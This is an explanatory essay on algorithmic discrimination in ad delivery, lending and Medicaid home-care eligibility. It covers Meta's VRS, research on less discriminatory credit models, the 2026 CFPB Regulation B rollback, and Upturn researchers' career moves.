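The settlement covered only housing. On December 1, 2022, Real Women in Trucking (2022), a nonprofit that advocates for women truck drivers, asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to investigate Meta for gender and age discrimination in job adverts. Upturn and the law firm Gupta Wessler were the group's co-counsel (Ebadolahi and Romer-Friedman, *Upturn and Gupta Wessler file EEOC charge against Meta*).

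According to Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022), the charge lists about 80 adverts from Meta's public archive that had skewed audiences. The charge requests an investigation and is not a finding that Meta broke the law. The adverts came from real employers, which the 2019 audit's did not, but the group picked examples that supported its case, so the sample can't show how common the problem was. Meta replied that it was working with civil rights groups, academics and regulators to make its advertising fairer.

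The following month Meta announced VRS, which it chose to extend to job and credit adverts as well. No court set targets for those.

### Does VRS work?

Imana and colleagues, who included Korolova from the 2019 audit, ran the first independent test of VRS. They bought 36 pairs of identical adverts and labeled one advert in each pair as housing, which switches VRS on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, racial variance was above 10 percent without VRS and below 10 percent with it. Gender variance was usually small even without VRS.

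This result is partly circular. The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the results of adverts with VRS on. Those adverts will tend to be close to their own average. The test still shows that VRS makes different adverts reach a similar mix of people.

The results on cost don't depend on that estimate. On average, VRS cut the number of people an advert reached by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 percent. For one hair-product advert, VRS often lowered the number of people reached in both groups being compared. The researchers also tried another method, which they call budget-splitting, and reached more people in every group for less money than with VRS.

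VRS also seemed weaker outside housing. The hair-product advert's audience was 43 to 44 percent Black when the advert was labelled as housing, but 55 to 60 percent Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advert, close to the 60 to 65 percent without VRS. This comparison used only one advert, repeated three times, but it suggests that Meta did less where no court had set targets.

Upturn turned this research into a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a fair system should count how many people see an ad, not how many times it is shown. Under VRS, Meta could show a job ad to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times, and the measured gender split would be even.

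She also criticizes the targets for counting small and large adverts equally. Meta could meet them by fixing only small adverts. In a sample of political adverts that Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all showings. They describe the possibility as a loophole and do not claim that Meta is known to have used it.

The U.S. Department of Justice told the court that the agreement would end on June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta can now change or drop VRS without breaching the agreement, and no longer has to submit its results to an outside reviewer. The government's promise not to sue over the same practices during the agreement would also have ended. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but an agency would have to be willing to bring a new case.

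### Bogen, Rieke and Robinson

Bogen worked on Meta's response to the federal case. She co-authored the 2023 paper by Timmaraju and colleagues, which lists her as a Meta employee and presents VRS as the company's own design. She is not among the seven engineers credited with equal contributions, so she may have worked on policy or the definition of fairness rather than the code.

In 2019, Bogen and her co-authors listed several possible remedies. Facebook could turn off optimization for some ads, move jobs and housing to a separate listings service, let advertisers set their own demographic goals, or make its delivery system meet a fairness standard. VRS takes the last approach, which let Meta keep its personalized auction. In the Meta paper, Bogen and her colleagues wrote that even experts had struggled to say what fairness should mean in particular settings. She later became founding director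 of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, where her work includes a 2026 study of lending.

Rieke was Upturn's managing director until 2022, when he joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC announced that Alvaro Bedoya, a new commissioner, had made him chief of staff and an attorney-advisor. Bedoya had founded a privacy center at Georgetown's law school and, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Former FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya Joins Economic Liberties as Senior Advisor*, warned about workplace surveillance while at the commission. Rieke could advise him on such issues, but his title does not show that he shaped any particular case, because the commissioners vote on cases together and other staff investigate them.

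President Trump fired Bedoya in March 2025. Bedoya challenged the dismissal in court, then resigned in June, according to Privacy Daily's *Ex-FTC Commissioner Bedoya Joins Antitrust Organization* (2025).

Robinson, Upturn's other co-founder, wrote *Voices in the Code* (2022), a book about how patients, surgeons and officials worked out the rules of the US algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. He presents public participation as a slow and imperfect but workable way to settle moral questions in software. He taught at Apple University, Apple's internal training program, and later joined OpenAI to work on safety. There he co-wrote *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study of whether ChatGPT answers people differently when their names suggest a different gender or race. The researchers changed only the user's name, compared the answers and found that harmful stereotypes were rare.

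### Working inside or outside

One view is that such moves bring civil rights methods into the organizations that build or regulate automated systems. Meta (2023) made a version of this argument for VRS, writing that it could not "wait for a consensus" on fairness before acting. OpenAI's name-swapping test also closely resembles the outside audits that civil rights groups run.

The opposing view is that companies need critics they don't employ. In the Special Ad Audience study, Rieke and his co-authors wrote that investigation falls to outsiders because companies "might not be incentivized to measure and address the externalities they cause". Imana and colleagues cite a similar call by AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, for "adversarial audits" fully independent of Meta. Their argument implies that a group loses something when its auditors join the companies they used to test, though none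 of them were writing about former Upturn staff.

Bogen's move gives some support to both views. Meta deployed VRS, which appears to reduce racial gaps in housing adverts, and she helped present it to other researchers. But the 2019 audit had counted the people each advert reached, while VRS counts showings, a weaker measure that the settlement specified. It took outsiders, including one of Bogen's former co-authors, to show that adverts with VRS reached fewer people. Upturn and its academic partners kept testing and criticizing the system after she joined Meta.

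At OpenAI, Robinson and his colleagues could compare their artificial tests with real ChatGPT conversations. Outside auditors can repeat the name-swapping tests, but they normally cannot see users' private chats and have to rely on OpenAI for evidence about what happens in them.

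## Algorithms for loans and home care: Logan Koepke and the researchers who stayed

Logan Koepke stayed at Upturn after Bogen, Rieke and Robinson left. His Upturn staff biography lists him as project director, and a research paper from June 2026 still lists him at Upturn. He studied history and political science at Northwestern University and worked on civil rights litigation in Washington. After working on pretrial risk scores and police phone searches, he turned to the models that lenders use.

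He had started at Upturn with a project on adverts for payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that borrowers usually have to repay from their next paycheck. His Upturn biography says the project "led Google to ban payday loan ads", without explaining how. This is decent evidence that Upturn worked on the issue, but it doesn't show that Google would have kept the adverts otherwise.

### Why a fairer model may cost nothing

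In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that lenders can sometimes narrow the gap between groups without getting worse at predicting who will repay a loan. People often assume this is impossible because they think there is one best model. But many models can be equally accurate while making their mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. For example, if a model is wrong about one person in a group of ten, that person could be any of the ten, so there are ten possible models with the same accuracy.

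Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans of the same size, and 60 people in each group would repay. A lender is choosing between two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men approved | 70 | 60 |
| Women approved | 50 | 60 |
| Applicants rejected who would have repaid | 5 men, 15 women | 10 men, 10 women |
| Applicants approved who will default | 15 men, 5 women | 10 men, 10 women |
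| Correct predictions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

With either model, the lender makes 120 loans and 20 borrowers default. But Model A's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women, while Model B approves both at the same rate. Model B is a less discriminatory algorithm because it serves the same business purpose about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

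Real cases are harder, partly because groups may repay at different rates. The gain also depends on how many mistakes the model makes that could be redistributed. A perfect model makes none, and an accurate one makes few, even if its gap is large. Black and colleagues reply that models used for hiring, housing and credit are usually far from perfect. They claim that a fairer alternative "almost always" exists, but concede that a search may not find one with a much smaller gap.

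Developers search for alternatives by varying the choices they make while building a model, such as which facts about applicants to include or how many times to run through the training data. They then compare the finished models on accuracy and approval gaps. In one experiment that the article describes, researchers varied a single stage of building a criminal risk tool and found models within 1 percent of the original's accuracy that cut the racial gap by more than 10 percent. An independent monitor also found several alternatives to the model used by Upstart, an online lender, that performed comparably and reduced the disadvantage to Black borrowers.

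### A duty to search

Even if a company justifies its practice in a disparate impact case, the person suing can traditionally still win by identifying a less harmful alternative. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes how this could require a rejected loan applicant to produce a credit model as accurate as the lender's, with a smaller gap between groups. Few applicants have the data, money or computing power to do this.

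Koepke and his co-authors want to put more of the burden on lenders. A lender would have to justify a model with unequal effects by showing that it had made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. They also want regulators to require such searches directly. They acknowledged that no court had yet ruled on the idea.

One objection is that a company can't prove that no better model exists. The paper proposes only a documented search, with the effort depending on its cost and the size of the gap. Such a search is more practical for algorithms than for, say, job interviews, because a developer can test two models on the same data.

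Another objection is that choosing a model for its racial effects is itself racial discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing that almost everyone who would be promoted was white. In 2023 the court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Black and colleagues reply that a lender choosing between models before using them doesn't take away anything an applicant has already earned, and that the chosen model need not use an applicant's race. This is a good answer when the search uses race only to compare finished models. They admit the law is less clear about some newer techniques.

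Lenders may also care about more than overall accuracy, since approving someone who defaults can cost more than rejecting someone who would have repaid. Both models in the example above produce the same number of defaults, but a stricter definition of equal performance generally leaves fewer alternatives. A model that narrows the gap between Black and white applicants may also widen the gap between Hispanic and white applicants. A gap that looks small in the lender's test data may be larger among new applicants, so developers need to check it on held-back data.

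The authors would guard against excessive strictness by making lenders justify both how they measure performance and how much of it they would give up. Otherwise a lender could reject every alternative over a trivial difference in performance. Upstart's monitor warned that testing on those terms "risks simply becoming window-dressing".

### What happens inside lenders

Koepke and Mingwei Hsu, another Upturn co-author of the 2024 article, then studied what lenders do in practice, along with their former colleague Bogen. For *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), the team interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organizations.

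Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance. Staff usually begin by rating how much a model could affect customers. They check its inputs for protected characteristics, such as race, and for close substitutes. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. For the riskiest models, they also compare results between groups, often by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. In the example above, Model A's ratio is 50 ÷ 70, or about 0.71, and Model B's is 1.

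Lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race except for mortgages, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses, much as Meta does for adverts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had published a paper on the method, which made lenders more comfortable using it.

Most lenders that find a gap remove one input at a time and retrain the model. Several interviewees considered this too crude for modern AI. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the original.

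Interviewees said that lenders did this work mainly because regulators regularly examined them. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Bank examiners can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, whereas the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. The examinations also limited what lenders tested for. One engineer said that firms had little interest in characteristics other than race and sex because regulators were satisfied with those two.

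When staff found a fairer model, business executives could still refuse to use it. Some modelers rejected any measurable loss of performance. A vendor noted that the same firms might let a model's performance fall by 2.5 to 5 percent before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination.

Many lenders also kept racial data from the people building their models for fear of breaking the law, and some did not let them see the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another lender let its modelers use an automatic bias checker but limited how often they could run it, so that they could not work out customers' demographics from the results.

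The interviews support the central premise of the 2024 article, that companies rarely look for fairer models unless forced to. But they suggest that a legal duty to search could produce a lot of paperwork and few better models. Some lenders mainly wrote explanations that they expected examiners to accept. One often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, because it believed it could defend those models as standard practice.

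The team recruited interviewees partly through its own professional contacts and did not interview anyone from smaller lenders. Interviewees may also have made their employers sound more diligent than they were. The study describes in detail how compliance works but does not estimate how much it has narrowed gaps in lending.

### The lending rule of April 2026

By the time the study came out, the federal government was dismantling much of the system it described. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule changing Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removed disparate impact from the regulation, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricted lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

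The bureau now reads the act as banning only intentional discrimination. In the example above, a lender using Model A would not violate the revised regulation just because the model approved fewer women, even if Model B were available. The lender could still break the law by choosing Model A in order to reject women.

The government had taken this position for the first time in nearly 50 years, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments it received were opposed. It had already told its examiners not to assess bias "based solely on statistical evidence", which Koepke and his co-authors say essentially ended reviews of disparate impact.

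The change appeals to banks because it may reduce both compliance and litigation risk, as the law firm Winthrop writes in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. Critics expect more unjustified loan rejections. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns in *NFHA Sues CFPB ECOA Rule Change* that lenders will be more likely to use harmful policies and algorithms.

The alliance, another nonprofit and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in May. BLDS provides statistical analysis to financial institutions and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second lawsuit, which Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

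The courts still have to decide whether the act itself covers disparate impact. Koepke and his co-authors write that courts have consistently found that it does. But Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims and that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well rule against them. The plaintiffs in the May case did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027.

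Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. For a credit card or car loan, a borrower's protection therefore depends more on state law and on how courts read the federal credit act. Lenders that operate nationally may keep one testing program to satisfy the stricter states. But if lenders tested mainly because of federal examinations, as the interviews suggest, many will probably test less.

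### One person, five answers

Koepke's group looked for better lending models, while their colleagues reached a much harsher conclusion about home care. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) examined how states decide who can get help through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, with tasks at home such as bathing, dressing and eating.

Federal law limits much of this care to people who would otherwise need to be in a nursing home or another institution. Each state sets its own standard for this need and applies it with a level-of-care algorithm, a scoring rule for deciding whether someone is impaired enough to qualify. The researchers used public records requests and published documents to compare the rules in Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, D.C.

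All five use the same questionnaire of more than 250 questions, but their algorithms count different answers. New Jersey's uses 12 questions and Nebraska's about 70. The researchers ran one real person's anonymized answers through all five. This person was incontinent, had severe pain and poor balance, and had survived a stroke. They needed some physical help with personal hygiene and dressing their lower body, and a lot of help with housework and shopping. For bathing and walking, they only needed someone to set things up.

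| Place | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Eligible | Limited in at least three daily activities, with a medical condition or treatment |
| Mississippi | Eligible | 87.5 points; 50 needed |
| Missouri | Ineligible | 9 points; 18 needed |
| Washington, D.C. | Ineligible | 7 points; 9 needed |
| New Jersey | Ineligible | Too little need for help with daily activities |

Nebraska looks for particular combinations of needs, while Missouri adds up points. One person's answers matched one of Nebraska's combinations but earned only half the points required in Missouri. That person had received home care in Missouri for years and wanted to stay at home, but lost eligibility when the state changed its algorithm.

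Upturn had tried to limit the damage from that change. When Missouri published a draft in 2018, Upturn and Legal Services of Eastern Missouri estimated that 66 percent of the people then eligible would lose eligibility. Advocates took this figure to the state, which had a consultant test a later version, and the consultant predicted that the eligible population would shrink by 19 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, and the state may have had other reasons to revise its plan, but Upturn's analysis plausibly helped keep people from losing care. Missouri did not report any tests of the final version, which it introduced in October 2024.

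Osman and colleagues conclude that "there is no such thing as a good LOC [level of care] algorithm". They reject the idea that standardized scoring makes these decisions fair. In their view, states use the algorithms to control spending and present a political choice about who deserves help as a technical measurement. They want universal home care, with assessments used to plan people's care rather than to exclude them.

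The comparison is strong evidence that the algorithms do not measure an objective level of need, but it doesn't show that every rule would be bad. A national standard could remove the differences between states, and a generous one could cover far more people. The researchers accept that resources are limited and suggest letting people choose which services matter most to them. That could help someone plan their own care, but a state would still have to decide how to divide a fixed budget between people. Without a scoring rule, caseworkers might make those choices less consistently and less visibly.

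### Can one kind of algorithm be fair and the other not?

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the algorithms serve different purposes. A credit model predicts whether a borrower will repay, which the lender can later check. Two models can therefore predict equally well but have different gaps between groups. A level-of-care algorithm applies a threshold set by the state, and no later event can show whether someone deserved 18 points. Missouri could redistribute points to narrow a racial gap without changing how many people get care, but many who need help would still go without it.

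Both groups also accept exceptions. Osman and her colleagues support changes that make an algorithm less harmful while advocates campaign for universal care. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Koepke and his co-authors write that companies should not use some models at all, however hard they have searched for alternatives. Their example is tenant screening based on criminal, eviction and credit records, because they think discrimination has shaped those records too much for a better model to correct.

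The lending proposal and *Calculated Need* differ in how far they accept the institution using the algorithm. Under the lending proposal, banks would still decide who gets credit but would choose more carefully among models that meet their business needs. *Calculated Need*, published around the time Upturn adopted its more anti-corporate mission statement, rejects the state's basic approach to rationing care. Its criticism could apply to lending too. A bank can measure how much profit it would lose by using a fairer model, but how much it should have to give up is also a political question.
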